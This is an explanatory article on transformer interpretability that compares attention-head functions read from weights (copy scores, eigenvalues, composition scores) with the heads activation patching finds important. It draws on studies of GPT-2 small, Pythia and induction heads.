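# Do attention heads identified from their weights match those that activation patching finds important?

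## Two ways to find out what an attention head does

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It moves information from one position in a text to another. Much of the research on this topic uses GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, which has 144 heads in 12 layers of 12. Researchers write "head 9.6" for head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

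Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained network does by the computations of its parts. Researchers in the field have two main ways to find out what an attention head does. They can read the head's weights, which are numbers fixed by training that stay the same for every input. Or they can run the model on a task, replace the head's output with something else, and measure how much the answer changes. A label such as "copying head" can come from either method, and you can't tell from the label which one was used. Most of the evidence on whether the two methods agree dates from 2021 to 2024 and concerns models of roughly GPT-2's size, which are tiny by the standards of 2026.

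### The residual stream and a head's four matrices

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector by looking it up in an embedding matrix, E. Each position in the text then has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing itself. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, U, converts the vector at each position into one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Besides attention heads, the layers contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one position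 at a time.

Each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K produce a query and a key from the residual stream at every position. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j, after scaling and a softmax, gives the share of position i's attention that goes to position j. The value matrix W_V produces a value vector at every position. The head averages the value vectors, weighted by these shares, and the output matrix W_O maps the average back into the residual stream at position i.

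The four matrices only ever act in pairs. Queries and keys meet only in a dot product, so all that matters about them is the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ, the QK matrix. Values pass straight through the output matrix, so all that matters there is W_V·W_O, the OV matrix. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head adds to position i the vector

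Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_OV, where aᵢ = softmax(xᵢ · W_QK · Xᵀ / √d_h).

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, X stacks those vectors for all positions up to i, and d_h is the length of the head's internal vectors. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes when it attends there.

Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two matrices separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running a model once, saving every head's attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns fixed. If the model has attention layers but no MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, and the OV matrices account for everything the heads contribute. However, an OV matrix alone doesn't show whether the head ever attends to the tokens in question.

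### Reading the OV matrix in words

The OV matrix maps vectors to vectors, and its raw entries mean nothing to a human reader. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other gives a table that does mean something:

M = E · W_OV · U.

M has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row s and column t is the amount the head adds to the logit of t if it puts all its attention on s. This is the vocabulary reading of a head. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, M has about 2.5 billion entries, so nobody reads all of them.

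A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show what copying looks like. The numbers are invented:

| Head attends to | Mary | John | store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | +4 | −1 | −1 |
| John | −1 | +4 | −1 |
| store | −1 | −1 | +4 |

This head raises the logit of whichever token it attends to and lowers the others. The large numbers are on the diagonal, which marks it as a copying head. If every sign were flipped, the head would suppress whichever token it attended to.

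In real models the product needs some adjustment, because earlier layers alter a token's vector before it reaches a head in a late layer. In GPT-2, the first MLP alters it a great deal. *Copy Suppression* (2023), which studies one head in GPT-2 small, therefore passes each embedding through the first MLP before multiplying, and treats the result as the token's "effective embedding". Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, list this variant and another that applies the model's final normalisation step to the head's output. So a vocabulary reading needs no task but involves some choices about the head's typical input.

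### Two measures of copying

Since nobody can inspect billions of entries, researchers boil the diagonal down to a single number. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of M is a weighted combination of tokens that M maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue λ is the multiple. A positive eigenvalue therefore marks a group of tokens (all plural nouns, say, or the different capitalisations of one word) whose members raise one another's logits. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, writes the measure out as

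Σλᵢ / Σ|λᵢ|,

which runs from −1 to 1 and comes out near zero for a random matrix. The three-token head has eigenvalues 2, 5 and 5 and scores exactly 1; with its signs flipped it scores −1. Suppose instead that the head answered Mary with John, John with store and store with Mary, again with +4 for the favoured token and −1 for the rest. The eigenvalues would be 2 and a complex pair of magnitude 5, the sum would be −3, and the score would be −0.25.

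The measure captures the diagonal only in aggregate, because a matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. For example, if attending to Mary adds 5 to Mary's logit and −8 to John's, and attending to John adds 1 to Mary's and −1 to John's, the eigenvalues are 1 and 3. That gives a perfect score, even though attending to John makes John less likely. Such cases seem to be rare in practice. In a one-layer model, the measure marked 10 of 12 heads as copying, which agreed with an inspection of the largest entries by eye.

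The copy score is instead the share of tokens for which a head attending fully to the token would rank that same token among its top outputs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues computed it for names in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the OV matrix and the unembedding matrix, applied the final normalisation, and checked whether the name appeared in the top five logits. In the two-token counterexample, a top-one version of this score is 50%, while the eigenvalue measure is at its maximum.

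Papers set different cut-offs for the copy score, both for how high the token must rank and for what share of tests must pass. When testing GPT-2 xl for copying, Elhelo and Geva require the token to rank first, not just in the top five. For Llama 3.1, which has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, they accept the top three. They count a head as implementing an operation if at least 15% of the test pairs pass, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. A head can therefore count as a "copying head" in one paper and fall well short in another. Both measures also miss looser kinds of copying. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads in somewhat larger models that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, without copying the words themselves.

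### What the labels mean

Calling a head a copying head based on its weights means that, across the vocabulary, its OV matrix makes a token more likely when the head attends to it. Name copying, or name moving, is the same claim restricted to names, so it concerns only a small block of rows and columns in M. Neither claim involves the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends, so a head could have a perfect diagonal in M and still always attend to the first token of the text.

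Calling a head an induction head is a claim about both its QK and OV matrices. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that came after it, and copies that token. Given a text of the form A B … A, it raises the logit of B. The copying appears as an ordinary diagonal in M. To do the matching, the head has to recognise position B by the token before it, but B's own embedding doesn't contain that information. An earlier head has to write it there, so the QK matrix of an induction head makes sense only in combination with the earlier head's OV matrix. Partly for that reason, many papers identify induction heads by their behaviour. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token after the earlier occurrence. This is evidence about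 the head in general, but it requires running the model, so it isn't a reading of the weights.

### Indirect object identification

Measuring what a head contributes requires a task with a clear right answer. Wang and colleagues introduced indirect object identification (IOI), the task that most later work uses. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for which the right next word is "Mary". One can solve the task by collecting the names so far, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, with the opening names in both orders, using 100 English first names that are each a single token.

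The measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary over John. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences. The logit difference suits the study of single heads because the final residual stream is a sum, and each head's direct contribution to the difference is one term in that sum, apart from the final normalisation.

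Every IOI sentence has a counterfactual version that keeps the template but replaces the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is intact and a name is still the natural continuation, but no name repeats, so nothing in the sentence indicates which name should come next.

### Patching one sentence

Activation patching measures how the answer changes when one component behaves as if the sentence had been different. To patch head 9.6 on the Mary and John sentence, we first run the model on the Alice, Bob and Charlie sentence and save the head's output at the last token, "to". We then run the model on the Mary and John sentence, replace the head's output at that position with the saved one, and let the model recompute everything downstream. If the logit difference falls well below its normal value, the head was carrying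 something that the answer depended on. Repeating this for all 144 heads ranks them by importance.

One can also patch in the other direction, copying an activation from the original run into the counterfactual run to see whether it restores the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising, call patching from the counterfactual run into the original run noising, and stress that the two are not symmetric. If the answer requires two heads together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either head is enough by itself, denoising one restores the answer, but noising one does not break it. A ranking from one direction can therefore omit heads that the other would find.

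The choice of counterfactual matters at least as much, since patching detects only what differs between the two sentences. Substituting three new names exposes heads that carry the identity or the repetition of a name, but not a head that merely signals that some name should come next, because that holds in both sentences. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed how much such details affect the results. They changed the second "John" to "Mary", which reverses the right answer, and restored heads one at a time over 500 prompts, counting a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. Using logit difference, they detected only one of the three main heads that, according to Wang and colleagues, copy the name to the output. Every head they detected was part of Wang and colleagues' account, so the method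 missed heads but raised no false alarms. Whether patching finds a head important depends on the counterfactual, the direction of patching and the threshold.

Ordinary patching also mixes two kinds of influence. Head 9.6 might add to Mary's logit directly, or it might change what a head in layer 10 attends to, which then adds to Mary's logit. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues devised for IOI, separates the two. To isolate the direct route from head 9.6 to the logits, they save every head's output on both sentences. They then rerun the Mary and John sentence with head 9.6 set to its counterfactual output and all other heads fixed at their original outputs, while the MLPs recompute. Head 9.6 can then affect the logit difference only through the residual stream and the MLPs. The same procedure can trace a route to another head's queries, keys or values, with one more run to measure how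 the altered input affects the answer. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 sentence pairs.

Ablation removes the head's contribution without inserting its contribution from another sentence. Zero ablation, which sets the output to zero, is crude because later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy and used mean ablation instead, replacing the output with its average over counterfactual sentences from the same template. An average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name repeats, because a name repeats in all of them.

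### The same head by both methods

The three-token head shows how the two approaches can give different results. If it puts 60% of its attention on Mary, 20% on John and 20% on "store" at the end of the IOI sentence, it adds 2.0 to Mary's logit and nothing to John's, and patching would rank it highly. If it instead puts 40% on each name, it adds 1.0 to each name's logit and contributes nothing to the logit difference. The OV matrix and the copy score are the same in both cases.

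Adhikari trained a model with one layer, one head and no MLP on a simplified version of IOI with six names. The model behaves much like the second case. In the vocabulary reading, each name strongly raises its own logit and slightly lowers the others. But the head attended to the two names about equally, and the model gave each a probability of about one half. Ablating the head would leave the logit difference near zero, even though the head helps rule out the other four names.

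Reading a head's weights gives evidence of its capacity, which is what it would do given suitable input, while activation patching gives evidence of its use, which is what it contributes on the inputs tested. Do the two methods identify the same heads in a large model trained on ordinary text?

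## Why the two results can match or differ

The formula for a head's output connects the two methods. At the last token of the IOI sentence, where the model gives its answer, a head adds Σⱼ aⱼ · xⱼ · W_OV to the residual stream, where aⱼ is the share of attention that goes from this token to position j. Let d be the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "John". The logit difference is the final residual stream multiplied by d, so the head's direct contribution to it is

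(Σⱼ aⱼ · xⱼ) · W_OV · d.

This formula leaves out layer norm, which rescales the residual stream before every head and before the unembedding. Layer norm divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which depends on everything added to the residual stream at that position so far. Ferrando and colleagues explain that if we treat the standard deviation as a constant, the rest of the operation is a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, and we can fold its weights into the next matrix. The formula is then exact for a slightly adjusted d.

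Now suppose we replace the head's output with its output on the counterfactual sentence, where the attention shares are a′ⱼ and the residual vectors are x′ⱼ. If only the direct path to the logits changes, the logit difference falls by

(Σⱼ aⱼ · xⱼ − Σⱼ a′ⱼ · x′ⱼ) · W_OV · d.

The effect of a patch therefore depends on the OV matrix, the head's attention on this input, and the contrast between the two prompts. A copy score measures only the OV matrix. Zero ablation is the special case in which the second sum is zero, so it also measures whatever the head writes equally on both prompts.

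In a real experiment the later layers usually recompute, so the formula becomes an approximation. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, measured how accurate it is in Pythia-410M, an open model with 24 layers of 16 heads. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, a mixture of B's and C's, followed by 50 A's and a cue to answer "various" or "successful". Neither answer is correct, but raising the number of B's from 50 to 150 shifts the logit difference between the two words. For each of four orderings of the symbols, they sampled 500 sets of heads, added up the heads' direct contributions to this shift, and compared the sum with the effect of intervening on the set. The correlation ranged from 0.841 to 0.923 for zero ablation and from 0.755 to 0.884 for patching. Direct contributions therefore predict total effects well in this model, though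 Li and colleagues caution that a correlation puts no limit on the error for any particular set. They also computed the contributions from the heads' actual outputs, with the attention already known, which is information that an analysis of the weights alone doesn't have.

### Three heads with the same copy score

An invented example shows how much the missing attention matters. Each of three heads adds 5 to the logit of a name if it attends fully to that name, and doesn't change the other logits. The counterfactual sentence uses three unrelated names, so the heads' outputs on that sentence add nothing to the difference between the logits of Mary and John.

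| Head | Attention to Mary | Attention to John | Fall in logit difference when patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.1 = 2.5 |
| B | near 0 | near 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 5 × 0.35 − 5 × 0.35 = 0 |

All three heads have the same copy score, but patching finds only head A. Head B writes nothing about either name because it attends to other tokens, perhaps the first one in the text. Head C writes about both names equally.

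A head's weights can suit it to a task even when its attention goes mostly to the wrong token. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (Xiao, Meng et al., 2024) describes a language model whose heads can use one another's attention patterns. In one prompt, Michelle has a burger, Helen a papaya and Carol a cannon, and the model has to complete "Michelle owns a kind of" with "food". The OV matrix of head 16.11 maps objects to their categories, as the task requires, but the head's own attention went mostly to "cannon". It moved to "burger" only after the head used the patterns of two others in its layer. In an ordinary transformer, the head could not have used those patterns, and its ability to map objects to categories would have gone largely unused on this prompt.

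A head that attends to the right place may still have little effect on the model's output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The paper compares two heads in the first layer that concentrate their attention about equally strongly, but only one has a large effect when ablated.

Head A's figure of 2.5 also depends on the counterfactual. In the swap that Zhang and Nanda used, the second "John" becomes "Mary" and the right answer becomes "John". If head A attends to whichever name is the right answer, it now puts 0.6 of its attention on John and 0.1 on Mary. Its contribution goes from +2.5 to −2.5, so the patch lowers the logit difference by 5. If head A instead attends to whichever name comes first in the sentence, the patch has no effect, because the swap doesn't change the opening names. This is true even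 though the head adds 2.5 to the logit difference in the original sentence.

### Influence outside the direct path

The formula leaves out the influence of heads that mainly change where later heads attend. For such a head, W_OV · d can be close to zero even though the total effect of patching is large. The vocabulary reading also misses this influence because it translates everything into output tokens. Conversely, ordinary patching can show a small effect for a head with a large direct contribution, because backup heads in later layers may write more than usual when the patch removes that contribution and so restore the answer.

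A copy score describes a head's direct path to the logits, so the fair comparison is with path patching from the head directly to the logits. If the score does not match the head's total effect, the head may just be affecting the logits indirectly, through later components.

### What distorts a weight reading

Passing each embedding through the first MLP corrects a vocabulary reading for part of what the earlier layers add to xⱼ. Xiao and colleagues used this correction outside GPT-2. They fed the first MLP's output into the OV matrices of their 6.9-billion-parameter model, looked at the top ten output tokens for each input, and reported better results than with the raw embedding. Patching evidence also supports using the first MLP, since *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) reports that it was the only MLP with a significant influence on IOI.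 The reading still omits what the later layers add to xⱼ, which probably matters more for some heads than others.

Biases are a smaller omission. GPT-2 adds a constant vector to every query, key and value, whereas Ferrando and colleagues leave biases out of their formulas, as many recent models do in practice. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, show how to put them back. With biases, the score that position i gives to position j is

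(xᵢ + c) · W_QK · (xⱼ + c′)ᵀ,

where c and c′ are constant vectors that one can calculate from the biases. Multiplying this out gives four terms. Two of them don't contain xⱼ, so they raise the scores of all positions equally and the softmax cancels them. The term c · W_QK · xⱼᵀ remains, and it gives some tokens a fixed advantage whatever the current token is. Someone who reads only the QK matrix would miss this preference. The value bias is harmless for patching: attention shares sum to 1, so it adds the same vector on every prompt and drops out of the difference. Zero ablation does remove it, which is one way for ablation and patching to disagree about a head.

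Position is a more serious problem for the QK matrix in newer models. GPT-2 adds position information to the embeddings, but most later models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The score then becomes

xᵢ · W_Q · R(i−j) · W_Kᵀ · xⱼᵀ,

with a rotation R that depends on the distance between the two tokens. There is in effect a separate QK matrix for every distance, and the plain product W_Q · W_Kᵀ describes none but the shortest. Franco and colleagues recover a single matrix by moving the rotations into the token vectors. This requires W_Q and W_K to be numerically well behaved, which they checked for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The result is convenient for analysis, but one still needs to know where the tokens are before one can work out the attention. The OV matrix doesn't have this problem. As *RoVE* (2026)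 points out, it remains one fixed matrix under rotary positions. A copy score therefore means much the same in a newer model as in GPT-2, while a claim about what a head attends to takes more work.

Many newer models also divide heads into groups that share one key matrix and one value matrix. Each head keeps its own query and output weights, so it still has its own QK and OV matrices, but the matrices within a group are not independent. If four heads in a group all get the label "copying", that may be weaker evidence than the same label on four heads that share no weights. Sharing also complicates patching, because changing a shared value changes every head in the group. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by patching each head's result after the attention step and before its output matrix, where the heads are separate.

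### What distorts patching

Instead of swapping names, researchers can build a counterfactual by adding random noise to the embedding of the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on IOI and detected different sets of heads. Under noise, head 0.10 appeared to harm the answer, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by signalling that a name occurs twice. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention behaviour had largely disappeared. They tentatively suggest that noise puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. If so, patching partly measures the damage done by the noise.

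The choice of metric matters most for heads that work against the right answer. With swapped names, Zhang and Nanda detected both of the main heads that lower the correct name's logit when they used the logit difference, but only one when they used the probability of the correct name. Accuracy is even cruder, because it can't fall below zero and a model near 100% can lose a lot of confidence without changing any answers. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on a copying task in which it saw four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. It got 99.5% of these items right, but none right on simple additions. The log-probability of the right answer showed changes in both cases.

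Even a good metric can pick out heads that aren't specific to the task. Huang ablated heads one at a time. Removing one of the five heads with the largest effects lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.41 on copying, but also by about 0.27 on the additions. In a larger rerun, the difference between the tasks was no bigger than one might expect from random heads (p = 0.27). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so removing them plausibly disrupts nearly everything the model does. Huang doesn't claim to have found the heads that perform the copying.

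The direction of a patch also affects the ranking, as Heimersheim and Nanda argued, and results from Li and colleagues indicate roughly how much. They selected heads by how much of the shift disappeared when they ablated the heads, and by how much of it they could recreate by patching in outputs from the other prompt. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of heads in both divided by the number in at least one. Sets selected by ablation alone had an average overlap of 0.58 with sets selected by both criteria, compared with 0.65 for sets selected by patching alone. Position mattered even more. Ablating the chosen heads at the last token removed 65% to 92% of the shift, but ablating them at the positions of the symbols removed at most 6%.

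Finally, the results can differ because of a bug in the code. An attention layer places the outputs of its heads side by side and multiplies them by one output matrix. Code that ablates a head must set that head's slice to zero before this multiplication, because afterwards each slice mixes the outputs of all the heads. Huang found existing code that zeroed the slice after the multiplication and compared it with the correct version. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. Anyone who compared the faulty list with a list of copying heads would have concluded, without valid evidence, that the methods disagree.

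Controls can reveal some of these problems. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* requires a patch to outperform two controls: the same heads patched from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens, and an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. If the patch with different tokens works just as well, the heads carry something other than token identity, which would count against labeling them "copying" heads.

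### Patching only the pattern or only the values

A patch of a head's whole output mixes a change in where the head attends with a change in what it finds there. It's possible to separate them. Write δⱼ = aⱼ − a′ⱼ for the change in attention and εⱼ = xⱼ − x′ⱼ for the change in content. The bracket in the patching formula then becomes

Σⱼ δⱼ · xⱼ + Σⱼ aⱼ · εⱼ − Σⱼ δⱼ · εⱼ.

A pattern-only patch inserts the counterfactual attention shares and keeps the original values, which measures the first term. An OV-only patch keeps the original attention shares and inserts the counterfactual values, which measures the second term. Because of the third term, the two results may not add up to the effect of patching the whole output.

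*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) uses patches of this kind on a model that processes images and text. Its key patch recalculates a head's attention scores to the image using keys from another run and the original query. This is narrower than a full pattern-only patch, since a change in the query can also redirect attention. The paper's value patch keeps the attention weights and adds the weighted difference between the new and old values.

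Li and colleagues reported scores for both patches on some of the heads they had selected in Pythia-410M. A score of 1 means the patch reproduced the whole shift in the answer, and 0 means it reproduced none of it.

| Order of the symbols | Heads | Pattern only | OV only |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's first | 10.2 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Alternating | 17.3, 10.2, 15.10 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 17.3, 14.7, 19.14 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
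| C's first | 19.6, 20.2, 13.5 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

In the first three orderings, most of the effect comes from the content the heads pick up, and changes in where they attend matter much less. With the C's first, both matter. A high OV-only score doesn't in itself support reading the OV matrix, because the matrix is the same in both runs and the patch changes the vectors that go into it. The score does show that changes in the attention pattern have little effect, so someone who knew the usual pattern could explain much of the result from the OV matrix. Where the pattern-only score is high, a copy score is unlikely to predict the effect. The figures cover a few heads in one model on an artificial task, and I don't expect the proportions to carry over to IOI.

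The choice of counterfactual can determine in advance how much of a head's effect comes from its attention pattern and how much from content. GPT-style models compute each position from that position and earlier ones only. In Zhang and Nanda's swap, the two sentences are identical until the second clause, so the residual vectors at the opening "Mary" and "John" are identical too. At those positions εⱼ is zero, and any effect a head has by attending to them must come from the attention pattern. Replacing all three names also changes the content, so the same head's effect on the same sentence can appear to come from attention in one experiment and from content in another.

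### Scoring the agreement

Suppose a weight reading labels 30 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as copying heads, and patching finds 5 important heads, all of them among the 30. Recall is the share of the heads found by patching that the weight reading also labels, which is 5 out of 5, or 1. Precision is the share of the labelled heads that patching also finds, which is 5 out of 30, or 0.17. Franco and colleagues use both measures, along with F1, which combines them into one number. They trace circuits using a head's QK matrix and the activations from a single run, and report high overlap with circuits from path patching and related methods. Because their method uses activations, this result doesn't test reading weights alone.

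Low recall is more worrying than low precision. Low precision is expected because a single task will use only some of the capacity in a model's heads. It is evidence against the weight-based reading only if someone has taken a head's label as a claim about the task. Low recall means that some heads matter to the answer for reasons that reading the weights didn't reveal.

Perfect recall could also be luck. If one assigned the 30 labels at random, the chance that they would include all 5 of patching's heads is

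(30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) / (144 × 143 × 142 × 141 × 140) ≈ 0.0003.

So luck is a poor explanation in this case. But with only five heads to find, the evidence weakens quickly as recall falls. A random selection would include at least three of the five with probability about 0.06, so a recall of 0.6 would be hard to tell from luck.

Labelling heads at random across the whole model is also too weak a baseline. Heads that write to the logits tend to be in late layers, and if copying heads are there too, the two lists will overlap for that reason alone. Suppose all 30 labelled heads and all 5 heads found by patching are in the last four layers, which have 48 heads. The chance that all 5 are labelled is then about 0.08, compared with 0.0003 if the labels were spread at random across the whole model. Huang and Li and colleagues both compare their selected heads with random heads from the same layers,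 and comparisons between weights and patching should do the same.

One could also skip the cut-offs and compare how copy scores and patching effects rank all 144 heads. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It works well when the whole ranking is meaningful. Huang, for example, got 0.974 between two halves of the same data. But it can mislead when a task uses few heads. If two methods agree exactly on the top five heads and order the other 139 at random, the rank correlation is only about 0.10. In such cases it makes more sense to compare the sizes of the effects and the heads at the top. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) does this when it checks a fast approximation of patching against full patching in Llama-3.1-70B, and finds strong agreement on both.

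## Induction heads, from two-layer models to few-shot tasks

Induction heads are the best-known heads whose job researchers worked out from weights. They are a demanding case because researchers have to interpret two heads and the connection between them correctly. This weight analysis holds up well in very small models. The evidence from larger models is harder to interpret, partly because most studies find induction heads by their attention patterns without examining their weights.

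### Reading an induction head from its weights

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose a text mentions "Mary Smith" near the start and "Mary" again later. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, so it writes a transformed copy of "Mary" into the residual stream at "Smith". In the second layer, the induction head's query at the later "Mary" matches the key at "Smith", and the head copies "Smith" to the output.

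Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition for when one head's output feeds into a later head's keys. Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what information it moves.

K-composition makes it possible to read the matching step from weights. Write W¹_OV for the OV matrix of the previous-token head and W²_QK for the QK matrix of the induction head. The previous-token head adds x_{j−1} · W¹_OV to the residual stream at position j, so the part of the attention score from position i to position j that passes through it is

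xᵢ · W²_QK · (x_{j−1} · W¹_OV)ᵀ = xᵢ · [W²_QK · (W¹_OV)ᵀ] · x_{j−1}ᵀ.

The matrix in square brackets is the same for every input. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix on both sides gives a table with a row for each possible current token and a column for each possible token just before position j. If the diagonal is large and positive, the head attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one. The eigenvalue measure that detects copying in an OV matrix can therefore detect this matching.

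Even an ideal table doesn't determine how much the head attends to the match, because that also depends on the length of the text. Suppose a match adds 6 to the attention score, after scaling, and everything else adds 0. In a text of 100 tokens with one match, the match gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 99), or about 80% of the attention. In a text of 1,000 tokens, again with one match, the same weights give it about 29%.

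### The composition score

To find out which heads feed which, Elhage and colleagues defined a composition score. For K-composition it is

‖W²_QK · (W¹_OV)ᵀ‖ / (‖W²_QK‖ · ‖W¹_OV‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For Q-composition the numerator becomes ‖W¹_OV · W²_QK‖, and for V-composition the later head's OV matrix takes the place of its QK matrix throughout. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 0 means that the later head cannot read anything the earlier one writes. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the value they would expect from random matrices of the same shape.

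Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows that the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines between the directions the earlier head writes in and the directions the later head reads from. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of the IOI study.) For random orientations, the squared score averages exactly one over the width of the residual stream. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, so a typical chance score is about √(1/768), or 0.036. Even a perfect match can score far below 1. If the earlier head wrote equally strongly in 64 directions, the most a GPT-2 head can use, and the later head read equally strongly from only those directions, the score would be 0.125.

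Flipping the sign of every entry in the QK matrix also leaves the score unchanged, even though a head that attended to matching tokens would now attend away from them. A high score shows that two heads have a strong channel between them, but the eigenvalues are needed to show that the channel produces attention to matching tokens.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, K-composition between one previous-token head and several second-layer heads stood out. They later found a bug in the code behind their plot of the scores. The corrected plot still showed this connection, and it also showed that two of the induction heads draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. They also applied the eigenvalue measure to both steps, matching and copying, and every induction head ranked near the top on both. This result isn't circular, even though they had noticed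 these heads partly because of their high composition scores, because a high composition score doesn't make the eigenvalues positive or force the OV matrix to copy.

### What the ablation in the two-layer model tested

Elhage and colleagues checked the reading in two further ways. They ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help, and found that the heads attended where the theory predicted. They also ablated whole groups of terms in the equation for the logits.

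With the attention patterns fixed, the logits of a two-layer attention-only model are the sum of a direct term from the embedding to the unembedding, a term for each head, and a term for each pair of heads joined by V-composition. To separate these, Elhage and colleagues first ran the model normally and saved its attention patterns. In a second run, they fixed the patterns and saved each head's output but added nothing to the residual stream, so only the direct term reached the logits. In a third run, they inserted these saved outputs, so each head acted only on the original embeddings. Comparing the losses showed that the pairs had only a small effect. Most of the rest came from individual heads, and a further split pointed to those in the second layer, where the induction heads are.

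This agrees with the weights, which also showed little V-composition, with the strong copying in the second layer. However, the ablation removes terms in groups, so it doesn't rank individual heads. It also cannot test K-composition, as Elhage and colleagues point out. If you remove a previous-token head but keep the saved attention patterns, the induction head still attends to "Smith". The ablation therefore supports the copying part of the interpretation, while the evidence for the matching part comes from the eigenvalues and the test with random tokens.

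Gradient-based estimates can also miss the matching half of an induction head. When the head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to that token's key hardly alters the attention pattern. The gradient is then close to zero, so the previous-token information looks unimportant even though the head depends on it completely.

### Small models trained for one task

A more direct way to test an interpretation of a matrix is to replace the matrix with the one the interpretation describes. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, did this in a model with three layers of eight heads. They trained it to continue sequences of vectors in which each vector is a constant multiple of the previous one plus a fixed vector, without giving it the multiplier or the fixed vector.

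In the last layer, the QK matrices looked like identity matrices and the OV matrices like negative identity matrices. This suggests that each head attends to earlier vectors that resemble the current one and subtracts them. Bhargav and Gu replaced the QK matrices in five of these heads with an approximation to the identity, built from a random matrix and its pseudoinverse, and the model's mean squared error stayed at 0.0001. The heads' direct contributions also fit the idea that they subtract, since they pointed away from the right answer, as if correcting an overestimate from the first layer.

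The replacement is a good kind of test, but the result is less decisive than it looks. Bhargav and Gu don't report what happens when they insert a QK matrix with an unrelated structure, so the model may hardly need those attention patterns. An error quoted to one significant digit is also a coarse measure, and mean-ablating the middle layer's heads raised it only to 0.0002. The heads in this test are also not induction heads, because they compare vectors directly, without help from a previous-token head.

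The first layer of the same model shows how inspecting the weights can miss copying. Nearly all its heads attend to the previous vector, yet their OV matrices, plotted as a whole, look nothing like copying matrices. When Bhargav and Gu applied these matrices to residual vectors that the model had actually produced, the matrices roughly copied them, scaled by 2.1 to 2.5. A linear fit explained about 83% of the variance, compared with about 60% for random vectors. The plot hides this copying because about 84% of what the matrices write lies outside the space that the embeddings occupy.

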